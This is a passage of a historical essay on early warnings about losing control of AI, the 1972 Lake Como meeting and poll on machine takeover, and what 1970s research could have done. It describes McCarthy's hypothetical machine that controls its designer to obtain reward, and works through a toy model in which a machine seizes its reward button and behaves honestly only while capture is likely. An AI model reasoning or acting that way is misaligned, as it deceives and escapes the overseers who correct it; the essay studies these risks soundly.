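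Others thought the saying was a reason to worry. The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, but can count on a computer only in situations its programmer anticipated. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had recently warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge, and asked that people first work out what they wanted from the machines. Their argument was very close to Wiener's. Burck replied that the warnings rested on "supposition and extrapolation", and that their very existence showed that others were unlikely to overlook them. This reasoning is comfortable because it treats every warning as evidence that nobody needs to act on it. Burck also said that military and computer experts were already studying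 the problem of speed.

### Promising thinking machines

Simon and Newell were telling operations researchers that some computers could already think, at a time when IBM was telling its customers that computers could not. *Broken Promises & Empty Threat* (Technology's Stories, 2018) quotes their 1958 article, in which they predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

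This was partly because different people were talking to different audiences. A company selling accounting machines had to reassure office managers, while a laboratory funded by military grants had to make its work sound exciting. Hans Moravec, also quoted in Technology's Stories, recalled that many researchers got caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" because their first promises to ARPA had been much too optimistic. Burck noted that many researchers "shudder at the phrase 'artificial intelligence'" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain.

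Samuel made both claims in a single interview without contradicting himself. He thought that within twenty years or so, businessmen might discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with employees, but he scoffed at the idea that these computers would have a will. On this view, a machine can still be a tool no matter how capable it is. Sponsors could therefore look forward to more capable machines without the public having to worry that the machines would have a will of their own. Neither claim addressed Wiener's warning, which was about a very capable tool given the wrong instructions.

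### The science-fiction association

Samuel probably wrote so much about the will because that was the danger people knew from fiction. In December 1962 the magazine *Computers and Automation* printed *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computer stories by the mathematician Marcia Ascher. Her first theme was the domination of man by machines. In the early version, which she traced back to Butler's *Erewhon*, machines develop a consciousness and turn on their makers. Someone who heard that a professor feared intelligent machines would most likely imagine such a plot, and "machines have no will" is a good answer to it.

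The people who gave the warnings encouraged the association with stories. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, Wiener also used the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, and Clarke's *Playboy* article on thinking machines mentions Prometheus, Faust and Frankenstein. The stories made a difficult point memorable, but they also let critics respond to the story and ignore the point. Burck's article opens with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the "bombastic pages" of science-fiction magazines before it mentions any argument.

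AI researchers also had their own reputations to protect. Established scientists sometimes try to mark certain people or ideas as outside real science, which sociologists call boundary work. The temptation is strongest for scientists who are close to the boundary, as AI researchers were. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). A researcher who began to talk about machines taking over would have made the field easier for its critics to mock. There is no count of how many people kept quiet for this reason, so it is hard to know how much it mattered.

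### The missed forecasts

The early forecasts gave people another reason to discount the warnings. In a talk in 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. When Burck asked him about the prediction in 1964, he stood by it. Deep Blue beat the world champion forty years after the talk. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1964 that within thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved".

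Good was just as optimistic. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good guessed the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Some other famous predictions are less impressive in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article is also unreliable, as its author called Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot as ready to roam the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

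It is also unclear how many researchers shared this optimism. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no timetable, and he notes that sceptics had less reason to write one down. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. Simon and Minsky were therefore in a minority, though not a tiny one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also concludes that the early hype came mostly from a few prominent people, but it relies on Muehlhauser for this and so adds little independent support.

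The survey came after several disappointments, however, and people might have given earlier dates in 1962. Nobody seems to have asked them.

After the predicted dates passed, researchers mostly stopped publishing forecasts. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers urged their colleagues not to let expectations get ahead of the work again. This made it awkward to warn about advanced AI, because anyone who did so had to say that it might be coming, the same claim that had embarrassed the field.

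Some direct evidence shows that broken promises about AI calmed people down, but it concerns fears about jobs. Technology's Stories reports that fears of "cybernation", mass unemployment caused by computers, faded in the late 1960s as it became clear that the AI pioneers could not deliver. The same effect on fears of losing control of AI is an inference. Broken promises are also a poor explanation for the 1960s, since Wiener and Good published their main warnings when optimism was at its height, and no field formed then either. They matter more for the quarter-century after 1970.

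Failed predictions about AI should have weakened Good's warning more than Wiener's. Good's warning depended on a machine that could design machines better than engineers could, and each missed date was a reason to think such a machine was further off. Wiener's argument applied to factory controllers and war games, so Simon's mistake about chess had no bearing on it. Anyone who took both warnings as predictions that computers would take over would have discounted both.

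### Which replies were reasonable?

The most reasonable reply was that advanced AI was a long way off. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a Dartmouth participant, gave good reasons for thinking so. He said in 1961 that a computer could imitate the brain only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could do. Two years later he noted that existing artificial neural networks had at most a few thousand cells, while the brain had about ten billion by the estimate he used. He thought this line of research had "a long-range future" but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. If anything, he was too hopeful, since neural networks took nearly fifty years to win over most of the discipline.

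In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods AI researchers were using would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right. AI researchers hardly answered him, and when they did, they often misrepresented what he had said. Dreyfus thought they would fail, whereas Wiener and Good worried about what would happen if they succeeded. AI researchers were not very good at listening to outside critics of any kind, so they probably didn't neglect Wiener's and Good's warnings out of any special hostility to talk of danger.

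The sceptics were right that advanced AI was far off, but a distant danger can still be worth studying. John McCarthy's view that policy could wait is easier to defend, because a government can hardly regulate a machine that nobody knows how to build. Research is cheaper than regulation and usually has to start earlier. Some people at the time did look ahead. Firschein (1973) reported a study of AI's likely effects on society, which described machines as "still remote" from human thought, but the researchers still listed hypothetical products that AI might lead to and asked how each would affect society.

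## What happened when AI researchers met to discuss the danger in 1972?

In June 1972, ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como, discussing what intelligent machines might do to society. Donald Michie of Edinburgh, the wartime colleague of Turing and Good, organised the meeting, and nearly all the participants came from AI research or the computer industry. They listed dangers, including loss of control over the machines, and signed a short conclusion that committed nobody to further work.

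Michie's meeting had a founder, a host and money, at least for a week, all of which Good's appeal for an association had lacked. Some of the best-known people in the field agreed to come. It was probably the closest anyone came before 2000 to turning the early warnings into organised work. Historians knew very little about it until Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, went through the papers that Michie and the Foundation had left.

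### Two years of preparation

The Foundation's file on the meeting begins with a telephone call from Michie in August 1970. By April 1971 he was promising to address "some very startling social repercussions". He had in mind threats to people's jobs and to their picture of themselves as the intelligent species, as well as military dangers. His title was *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*.

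No source connects the meeting to Good's appeal, although he published it in the same year as that telephone call and had been close friends with Michie at Bletchley Park. Michie put Good's 1965 paper about the ultraintelligent machine on the reading list, but that paper is mostly about how to build such a machine. Powell does not mention the 1970 appeal among the readings.

Michie had not written anything substantial on the subject himself, so he relied on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory to persuade the Foundation. Gregory was an experimental psychologist who had helped him found the Edinburgh department and had since left for Bristol. He thought that inventions often have effects where nobody is looking for them. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also discussed a machine that acts as a judge. He thought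 that adding up good and bad outcomes could not settle whether to have such a judge, because the question was a moral one, and that the most important questions concerned "the ethics of responsibility". The Foundation asked the scientist and broadcaster Jacob Bronowski for an opinion, and he replied that a conference on the same theme and of the same standard as Gregory's paper certainly deserved support.

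By the time the group met, Michie's title had become *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Powell considers this a significant change. Researchers discussing responsibility have to ask what they ought to do, but if the topic is implications, they can ask what is likely to happen and count the good effects along with the bad. The meeting did go that way, but the new title is weak evidence that anybody intended it to. Michie may simply have borrowed the phrase from Gregory, who had called his own paper "Social implications of intelligent machines" even though he cared more about responsibility than anyone who went to Lake Como.

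### Who came and who was missing

Five of the ten came from universities. Michie, John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse all worked on machine reasoning or close to it, and Peter Landin came from Queen Mary College in London. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM, and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had earlier spent five years at ARPA. The tenth man, whom Michie wanted as a "lay assessor", was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject.

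Michie was proud of this mixture of academic, industrial and government experience, which was broader than that of the group at Dartmouth in 1956. But William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that besides "computerologists" the group had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

Gregory did not come. Seymour Papert of MIT, the California robotics researcher Nils Nilsson, and Bernard Meltzer of Edinburgh were invited but could not attend. Good was also absent, and Powell does not name him among the people Michie invited. The reading list was also narrow. Two of its papers, one by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes and one by Green, were technical and did not discuss social effects. Michie included a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who soon became the best-known critic of AI within the field. Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article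 in *Science*, the most careful argument anyone had yet made about losing control of a machine.

At least one psychologist did attend: Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University, who was married to the organiser. Her husband insisted in letters to the Foundation that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference. Olson wrote that he had no choice but to accept this, then grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees". Green's outline of the discussions does not mention her, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

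### McCarthy's letter

On 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting, McCarthy wrote to Michie to set out "the line I would take at Serbelloni". The letter's eleven numbered points are franker than anything the group signed later.

McCarthy began by accepting the premise of the warnings. He thought it was probably possible to make computer programs "more intelligent than humans in every way", which is almost exactly Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought this could take five years or five hundred, because researchers had yet to make some of the fundamental discoveries and most likely had not even identified the fundamental problems. Success might require a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

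This forecast is much more sensible than Simon's or Good's confident dates. But it fits badly with McCarthy's advice later in the letter, because someone who thinks a machine smarter than people could arrive in five years has less reason than most to put off thinking about it.

McCarthy then rejected some ideas from science fiction. He did not expect robots to live alongside people as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent with "just the next generation computer". This argument for Good's conclusion is simpler than Good's own, because it assumes only that engineers will keep building faster hardware, not that machines will redesign themselves.

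He also did not expect robots to want freedom or power, because human motives are complicated and someone would have to make a deliberate effort to program a machine to simulate them. He thought it would be easier and better to have computers tell people how to reach their goals within given constraints. He dismissed the story in which people hand their decisions over to computers with startling results. Adequate safeguards, he argued, would let people understand what would happen if they took a computer's advice, and with AI they would understand the consequences of different policies much better than they already did.

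McCarthy found AI's effect on people the hardest thing to predict. He thought AI was part of a larger question of how people would behave once they had complete knowledge of the universe and power limited only by the laws of physics. He wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover, and whether humanity would want to occupy the whole galaxy.

After these reassurances, McCarthy wrote in the letter that a lot depended on how people achieved AI. They might first understand intelligence and then write programs based on that understanding, which was the approach he advocated and thought most likely to succeed. Or they might build a system that improved itself without any human understanding the improvements. He wrote that this could be dangerous "if done without precautions and understanding". For example, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find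 it easier to do so "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

McCarthy gave this idea a single sentence, but it is the best thing in the letter. It combines Wiener's worry with Good's. The designer wants useful work but has given the machine a purpose that only resembles that goal, as in Wiener's bottle factory. The machine then achieves its purpose by influencing the person in charge of it, as in Good's story about the comfortable operators.

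The example also undermines McCarthy's claim that machines would not seek power unless somebody designed them to. Nobody programmed this machine to seek power over its designer. Its goal is to have the button pressed, and controlling the designer is a means to that, which Samuel would have called a subsidiary intention. McCarthy could have replied that his claim applied only to machines that people understand. In that case, the reassuring half of his letter holds only if researchers build the kind of machine he preferred. After 2012, most researchers instead trained neural networks that they only partly understood. The button problem is an example of what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later called reward hacking.

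McCarthy did not follow the idea up. He wrote that existing efforts of this kind were "too primitive to be dangerous", which was true in 1972. He concluded that policy on the use of AI at or above the human level "can wait till we know more about it". He reasoned that people who understood AI well enough to produce it would know much more about the consequences of each policy, and that one of the first things to ask an intelligent system would be what those consequences were.

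The first of these assumes that nobody can produce AI without understanding it, but McCarthy had just described a way to do that. The second has the same flaw as Good's docile machine, because a machine that had learned to control its designer would be a poor source of advice on regulating machines.

McCarthy also considered whether people should decline to use AI for scientific discovery, as mountaineers decline to land on the summit by helicopter. He thought that if science was going to become a game, it should happen later rather than sooner, because humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help. In a good forecast of the next few decades, he expected the programs that researchers could already write to raise productivity much as other inventions had, and to matter less than the home console and the information systems that would come with it.

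At the end of the letter, McCarthy was "somewhat doubtful" that the meeting would be useful and warned that "we may just waste each other's time".

McCarthy attended anyway. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote several histories of AI, stated in a 2016 book that he had "refused to join them" because he thought it too soon to speculate. Powell points out that this is wrong, since the Foundation's papers list him as an expert speaker. The letter may explain Boden's mistake, because its last paragraph, read alone, suggests that he would not attend. Powell makes a smaller mistake by placing McCarthy at MIT. He wrote to Michie on the letterhead of Stanford's computer science department, and he had worked at Stanford for ten years.

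### Five days at the villa

Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one to fill in on the first day and one on the last. The questions were how many years it would take to build machines with roughly adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty; whether human intellectual and cultural life would improve, atrophy or stay as it was; and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Comparing the two copies could show whether five days of argument had changed anybody's mind, but Powell does not report any of the answers.

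She does report the contents of Green's outline of the discussions, which lists these risks:

- people lose their freedom as they transfer decisions to machines;
- people lose control because they cannot understand complex systems;
- autonomous networks that run cities disregard human values;
- "political megalomaniacs" use machine intelligence as an aid;
- democracies become tyrannical, with better techniques for detecting, persuading and coercing people;
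- countries enter into "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

Powell says the group identified these risks "with significant accuracy", and it is a good list for 1972. About half of it concerns people using machines against other people. Loss of control is the closest item to what Turing, Wiener and Good had written about, but in the outline it results from complexity rather than from a machine cleverer than its owners. McCarthy's reward button does not appear in Powell's account of the outline.

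Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*, explained what the group meant by the networks that run cities. As ordinary computing developed, cities would in any case connect the computers that handled their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. The combined systems would then probably gain the ability to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of AI developed for robots in space and under the sea. People in the cities might come to depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control. In this scenario, nobody builds an ultraintelligent machine or makes one reckless decision, so it is hard to say when anyone should have objected.

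The group had some remedies. Bobrow suggested that the state control access to large databases to keep them from the megalomaniacs. The group proposed guarding against loss of control through research on programs that could understand other programs and systems that could understand other systems. Michie added in *Nature* that there might be procedures for auditing programs, and programs to teach people how the intelligent systems they used worked. Green's outline also suggested that computers could help check new policy proposals, which was McCarthy's idea of asking the machine.

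Someone could have turned these proposals into research projects, but nobody at the villa seems to have asked who would carry them out. According to Powell, the participants also did not want to consider whether the risks were a reason to limit their own research. When they discussed people merging with computers to form "mixed societies", they classed this as "controversial as to whether good or bad" rather than as a risk.

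The outline gave about as much space to benefits. Computers would help artists, composers and writers, enlarge the mental life of ordinary citizens, and add a great deal to scientific understanding of the universe. Michie hoped that intelligent factories would bring back the one-off goods that craftsmen used to make, and that an ordinary hobbyist might build a house or publish a book.

On the last day the group had to agree on a conclusion, which they all signed and sent to the Foundation. They wrote that "increasingly important social consequences" could now be seen to follow from computer science and automation, and that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". They did not propose another meeting, a study or a person to monitor the subject. Eight months later, Michie told readers of *Nature* that the outline was an early stage of a study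 he expected to take a number of years, but the others had not promised any such study.

### The poll

The same *Nature* article included the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, whose forecasts of human-level machines were fairly cautious. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, not cause it to atrophy.

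In 1972, nearly half of the specialists who gave an opinion thought there was a serious risk that machines would take over. This does not fit well with the idea that computer scientists as a group found the warnings ridiculous. Samuel's view that the danger was largely imaginary was respectable but far from unanimous.

It is unclear how reliable the figures are. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that Michie's article says almost nothing about method and does not make clear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell's archival work resolves part of this by identifying the poll as the questionnaire he had used at the villa. But nobody knows how he chose the 67, how many people ignored the request, or how many of the 67 skipped the takeover question. People who worry about a danger may be more willing to answer questions about it. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents,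 which may mean that a few left a question blank.

The wording is a bigger problem. A "substantial" risk could be 5 per cent or 50 per cent. "Ultimate" sets no date, so a respondent could tick "substantial" while thinking of the year 2500. Some respondents may also have pictured a takeover as a peaceful transfer of work to machines that run things better.

The answers about timing help to explain why such a worry led to so little. Grace puts the median estimate for human-level AI at fifty years away, longer than in almost all later surveys. (The respondents seem to have had only five dates to choose from, so some who meant thirty-five years may have rounded up.) Someone who expected the machines in about 2022, and saw a substantial risk of takeover some time after that, was worried about a problem their grandchildren would face. Ticking a box about it was easy, but working on it would have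 meant giving up research that offered jobs and grants.

### Michie's later attempts

Michie wanted to continue, and in 1973 he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence research. The £2,000 a year was roughly one ordinary British wage. He planned to consult the Serbelloni group again and to bring in outside witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted the group had treated only "superficially". Lord Balfour had advised against it because there "seemed rather little support" for the idea among the others. There is no sign that the study took place.

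He then tried to reconvene the group on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or enough participants. By this stage he was writing about the subject mainly to Balfour, the only member of the group from outside computing, to whom he complained that the AI researchers had lost interest. He began to look elsewhere for what he called "broadening influences", inviting Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford and whom he thought the right person to write a book on the subject, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. To make room for such people, he separated the Spetsai meeting from the regular Machine Intelligence Workshop. This made sense given Olson's criticism of the first meeting, but it also meant that AI researchers who came for the workshop would not come across the subject there.

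In 1977 he raised social implications at a Machine Intelligence Workshop in Leningrad, where he argued for collaboration between East and West. Sometime between 1973 and 1984 he also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh called "machine intelligence: philosophy, social implications and practice". The section on society would have focused on predicting how fast the technology would develop. Its one preliminary reading was *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), in which experts estimated when various AI products would be prototyped and then marketed, and said whether they thought the products desirable. The course would have taught students what specialists expected, but would not have given them a problem to work on.

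AI researchers were still willing to discuss AI's impact on society at a conference they were attending anyway. Their main international conference, held at Stanford in August 1973, gave three sessions to the funding, applications and impact of AI. But Michie could not find anyone who would give up time to study that impact between conferences, or anyone who would pay them to.

Michie's failure is informative because he had many of the advantages that Frickel and Gross describe. He was prominent in the discipline, edited its best-known series of conference volumes, and had already persuaded one rich foundation to help. But he lacked recruits, whereas Gaylin and Callahan had started the Hastings Center with a staff whose job was bioethics. Michie was trying to run his study in the spare time of people with other jobs, including himself, and he was increasingly busy defending his own department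 at Edinburgh.

### Was "too early" an excuse?

The main reason the participants gave for doing nothing was that it was too early to act. Powell argues that this was "disingenuous" and motivated partly by threats to their funding and partly by their own political and technological hopes.

Her best evidence is that the participants spent the week speculating. They filled in a questionnaire about a machine takeover and discussed merging with computers, which made it hard for them to claim that it was too early to speculate. She also shows that the plan became more optimistic as Michie's position got worse. In April 1971 he proposed to discuss only threats. By June 1972 he wanted to discuss benefits as well, and Lighthill had meanwhile been working on his review of British AI. For McCarthy, she puts less weight on money and more on his confidence that AI would solve the problems it created.

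The funding argument better explains why the outline contains so many benefits than why nobody followed up on the meeting. Lighthill was reviewing British research, but seven of the ten participants worked for American or Japanese institutions. He dated his report July 1972, the month after the meeting. Michie saw trouble coming, and wrote in February that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it", but he seems to have still hoped to win. If fear for their grants had kept people quiet, Michie should have been the first to drop the subject, but he was the only one who kept returning to it, through the worst years for his funding. Balfour had no research grant to lose, and he too was unsure that "the time is yet right to embark on any such exercise".

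Powell quotes McCarthy as saying that it was "too early to speculate", but her source is Boden, who wrongly says on the same page that he refused to attend. McCarthy's letter does not call it too early to speculate. He speculated throughout the letter and wanted to put off only policy. Someone can honestly think that we know enough to discuss a machine but not enough to regulate it. Someone chiefly concerned with protecting AI's reputation would also have been unlikely to volunteer the example of a machine that controls its designer, in a letter that ended up in the Foundation's files.

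Powell also thinks the group paid too much attention to machines with human abilities and too little to the harm that computers might do before such machines existed. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint Good might have made. The political scientists whose absence Olson noted would probably have agreed with Powell. If they had attended, the meeting might have led to more work on databases and surveillance, but it is not clear that it would have led to more work on losing control of advanced AI.

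It seems more likely that the participants meant what they said. Most of the specialists in the poll expected human-level machines to take more than twenty years, and they were right. Believing it was too early was also convenient, because it let everyone go back to research they enjoyed, and people do not examine convenient beliefs very hard. McCarthy had written that such a machine might be only five years away, but neither he nor anyone else at the villa seems to have said what evidence would show that it was no longer too early.

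A few years later, after Britain's Medical Research Council had supported a six-month pause in some genetic engineering experiments, Michie said it was conceivable that machine intelligence would one day raise legitimate concerns of the same kind. He would then "certainly support such a 'holding operation'". The geneticists' pause had depended on working scientists who understood the experiments well enough to recognise the danger and speak up. Michie had tried and failed to get £4,000 to start developing that level of understanding for machine intelligence.

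## Could useful research have been done in the 1970s?

The best defence of the researchers who did not pursue the subject is that they had nothing to study. No ultraintelligent machine existed in 1972, and Michie's proposed two-year study would mostly have collected opinions about one.

The sociologist Joan Fujimura, who observed cancer laboratories in the 1980s, argued in 1987 that scientists take up problems they consider "doable". For a problem to be doable, someone must be able to carry out the experiments, a laboratory must have room for them, and outsiders such as funders and journal editors must want the results. Fujimura (1988) described how one theory of cancer came as a package with recombinant DNA techniques for testing it, so scientists who adopted the theory also knew what to do next.

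A problem is workable if researchers can make progress on it with the tools, data and career paths available at the time. One way to judge the defence is to ask what a doctoral student who took Wiener and Good seriously could have worked on in 1972.

### The student's tools

The student would have had plenty of mathematics to work with. Wiener's point about speed belongs to control theory, the study of machines that adjust themselves by feedback. Control engineers already knew that a late correction can make matters worse, and they could often calculate how much delay was too much. Decision theory dealt with choices with uncertain results, and game theory with parties who want different things. In the early 1970s, economists were starting to work out how to pay someone whose effort the employer cannot see, and the operator of a very fast machine is in much the same position as that employer.

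Computer scientists had also begun to prove that programs meet their specifications. Robert Floyd published a method in 1967 and Tony Hoare another in 1969. These methods would have helped less, because Wiener was worried that the specifications themselves would be wrong.

Dynamic programming, which the applied mathematician Richard Bellman named in 1953, was probably the most useful tool. It finds the best series of decisions by starting at the end and working backwards, so that each choice accounts for the best choices available later. Bellman's paper on Markov decision processes, in which the result of each action depends partly on chance, appeared in 1957, according to KubeDojo's *Reinforcement Learning Roots*.

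Researchers had designed machines that learned from rewards before the 1970s. In a 1948 report, Turing described a machine in which a "pain" signal cancelled tentative decisions and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as an early example of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Michie, who organised the Lake Como meeting, also knew well how rewards shape a machine's behaviour, because he had built such a learner himself. Michie (1963) described this machine, MENACE, a set of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves, and Michie added or removed beads after each game depending on the result.

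Within three years the student could also have read two good accounts of how rewards and targets go wrong with people. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated reprint of a 1975 article, Kerr (1995) described an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they were underpaid but often kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

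Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once officials try to use it for control. He was talking about monetary targets and considered it a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. But the claims department and Wiener's bottle factory have a lot in common, and a student could have tried to state mathematically what they share.

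### A machine that can seize its own reward

The student could have started with McCarthy's remark that a machine might control its designer to get a reward button pressed. Suppose a machine earns one press for each day of honest work. It can instead spend a day, unpaid, trying to take over the button. If it succeeds, it gets five presses a day from then on. If its overseers catch it, they switch it off for good. The machine also cares a little less about later rewards, so a press tomorrow is worth 0.9 of a press today, a press the day after is worth 0.81, and so on. (All the numbers are invented.)

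Honest work forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Control of the button is worth five times as much, or 50, but it starts a day late, which reduces its value to 45. If *p* is the chance that the overseers catch the machine, an attempt is worth 45 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below about 78 per cent. Even with a 75 per cent chance of being caught, an attempt is worth 11.25, so the machine does better to try.

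More generally, let *r* be the daily reward for work, *R* the daily reward after a successful seizure, and *g* the value of tomorrow's reward relative to today's. Seizing wins when *p* < 1 − *r*/(*gR*). The student could then have changed the conditions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Chance of capture below which the machine tries |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Each press is worth twice as much | 78% |
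| Honest work earns two presses a day | 56% |
| Tomorrow's reward is worth half of today's | 60% |
| Overseers put a captured machine back to work | 97% |

Making each press more valuable does not discourage the machine from stealing, because the stolen presses become more valuable too. Giving it more presses for its work does help, as long as it cannot also increase the number it steals. Short-sighted machines are safer. Overseers who catch the machine and just put it back to work hardly deter it, because it loses only a day if its attempt fails.

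The most worrying result appears when the chance of capture changes over time. Suppose it is 75 per cent today and will fall to 50 per cent tomorrow. An attempt today is worth 11.25, while a day of honest work followed by an attempt tomorrow is worth 1 + 0.9 × 22.5, or 21.25, so the machine works honestly today. An overseer who watched it on the first day would conclude that it was safe, although its purpose is the same on both days.

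Measured by work done, which is the designer's standard, honest work is worth 10 and a successful seizure is worth nothing. Researchers now study this gap between the reward a machine receives and the one its designer intended. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways to exploit it: rewriting the reward function, manipulating the information that goes into it, and influencing the people whose feedback trains the machine. McCarthy's machine did the third. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out when a reward-seeking machine has a reason to tamper and described design principles that remove the reason. Their examples use more recent notation, but anyone who had read Bellman and thought about McCarthy's button could have taken up the question.

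The version with two actions would have taken an afternoon to work out. A thesis could have extended it to a machine that must learn by trial how likely it is to be caught, or to overseers who can inspect the machine only on some days.

### What the student would have lacked

The calculation works only because the person doing it has already thought of the cheat. Samuel's checkers program learned, but it could only choose among legal moves, none of which changed the scoring. A student could have added a bead to MENACE's boxes that meant "record a win", and the machine would have learned to prefer it. This would have been a good demonstration, but it would not have surprised the student. Researchers learn more when a system finds a cheat nobody has thought of, and no learning program in 1972 had enough ability, or enough freedom to act, to do that often. The student would therefore have had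 almost no data on how machines misbehave.

The student would also have had to guess which kind of machine to study. Most AI research, as Barto recalls, had turned from learning to symbolic programs, and AI researchers largely dismissed dynamic programming as a simple form of search. Betting on hand-written programs would have been sensible in 1972. But much of the difficulty in controlling present systems arises because nobody can read a neural network the way a patient reader can inspect every step of a hand-written program.

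Still, a few people did work on learning. In the late 1970s Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to test Air Force scientist Harry Klopf's theory that individual neurons seek something like pleasure and avoid something like pain. Barto explains in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding of Academic Research* that the theory was so far outside the mainstream that only money for basic research could have supported the project. He and his student Richard Sutton later developed some of the main methods of modern reinforcement learning. They found that Samuel's checkers program and Bellman's dynamic programming shared a basic operation, though neither man seems to have known of the other's work.

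A small, unfashionable group used mathematics from the 1950s to do lasting work on how machines learn from rewards, which is fairly good evidence that there was something to study. Nobody seems to have set up a similar project on how machines might learn to get rewards without doing the intended task.

### Weld and Etzioni's First Law

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two established AI researchers at the University of Washington, tried something close to the student's thesis. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. It gives two examples of obedient machines that do harm. In one, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a program frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

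Their solution was for planning programs, which search for a series of actions that will reach a goal. They defined two kinds of constraint:

- **dont-disturb(C)** forbids any action that makes the condition C false where it was true at the start. In symbols, if W₀ is the initial state of the world and Wⱼ the state after action j, every instance of C that holds in W₀ must also hold in every Wⱼ.
- **restore(C)** allows the program to make C false along the way, but every instance that held in W₀ must hold again in the final state, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

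A dont-disturb constraint overrides a human order, and a human order overrides a restore constraint. A program should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can only do so by destroying valuable files, but it may leave a file uncompressed if the user's order requires this. Both constraints are relative to the initial state, so the program does not have to fix problems that already existed. This also means dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because doing nothing satisfies them all.

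Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares the action's effects with each constraint. Suppose the action would delete a paper's file, and the constraint protects any file not on a backup tape. The planner can ignore the conflict only if the file never existed. If deletion happened only under certain conditions, the planner could prevent those conditions. Neither applies here, so it has to copy the file to tape first or find another plan. The check is quick, which mattered to Weld and Etzioni because they wanted a method that planners could use in practice.

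They stated their assumptions openly: the program knows everything relevant about the world, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable result. They called removing the first two assumptions the most important open question. A person also has to list in advance the things the program must not disturb, so the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have protected his bank balance only if he had thought to list it.

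A student could have written a simpler version of Weld and Etzioni's paper in 1972, because STRIPS, a 1971 planning program from the Stanford Research Institute, made much the same assumptions. Unlike the student, Weld and Etzioni had a practical reason to care, because they were building software agents that could delete real files.

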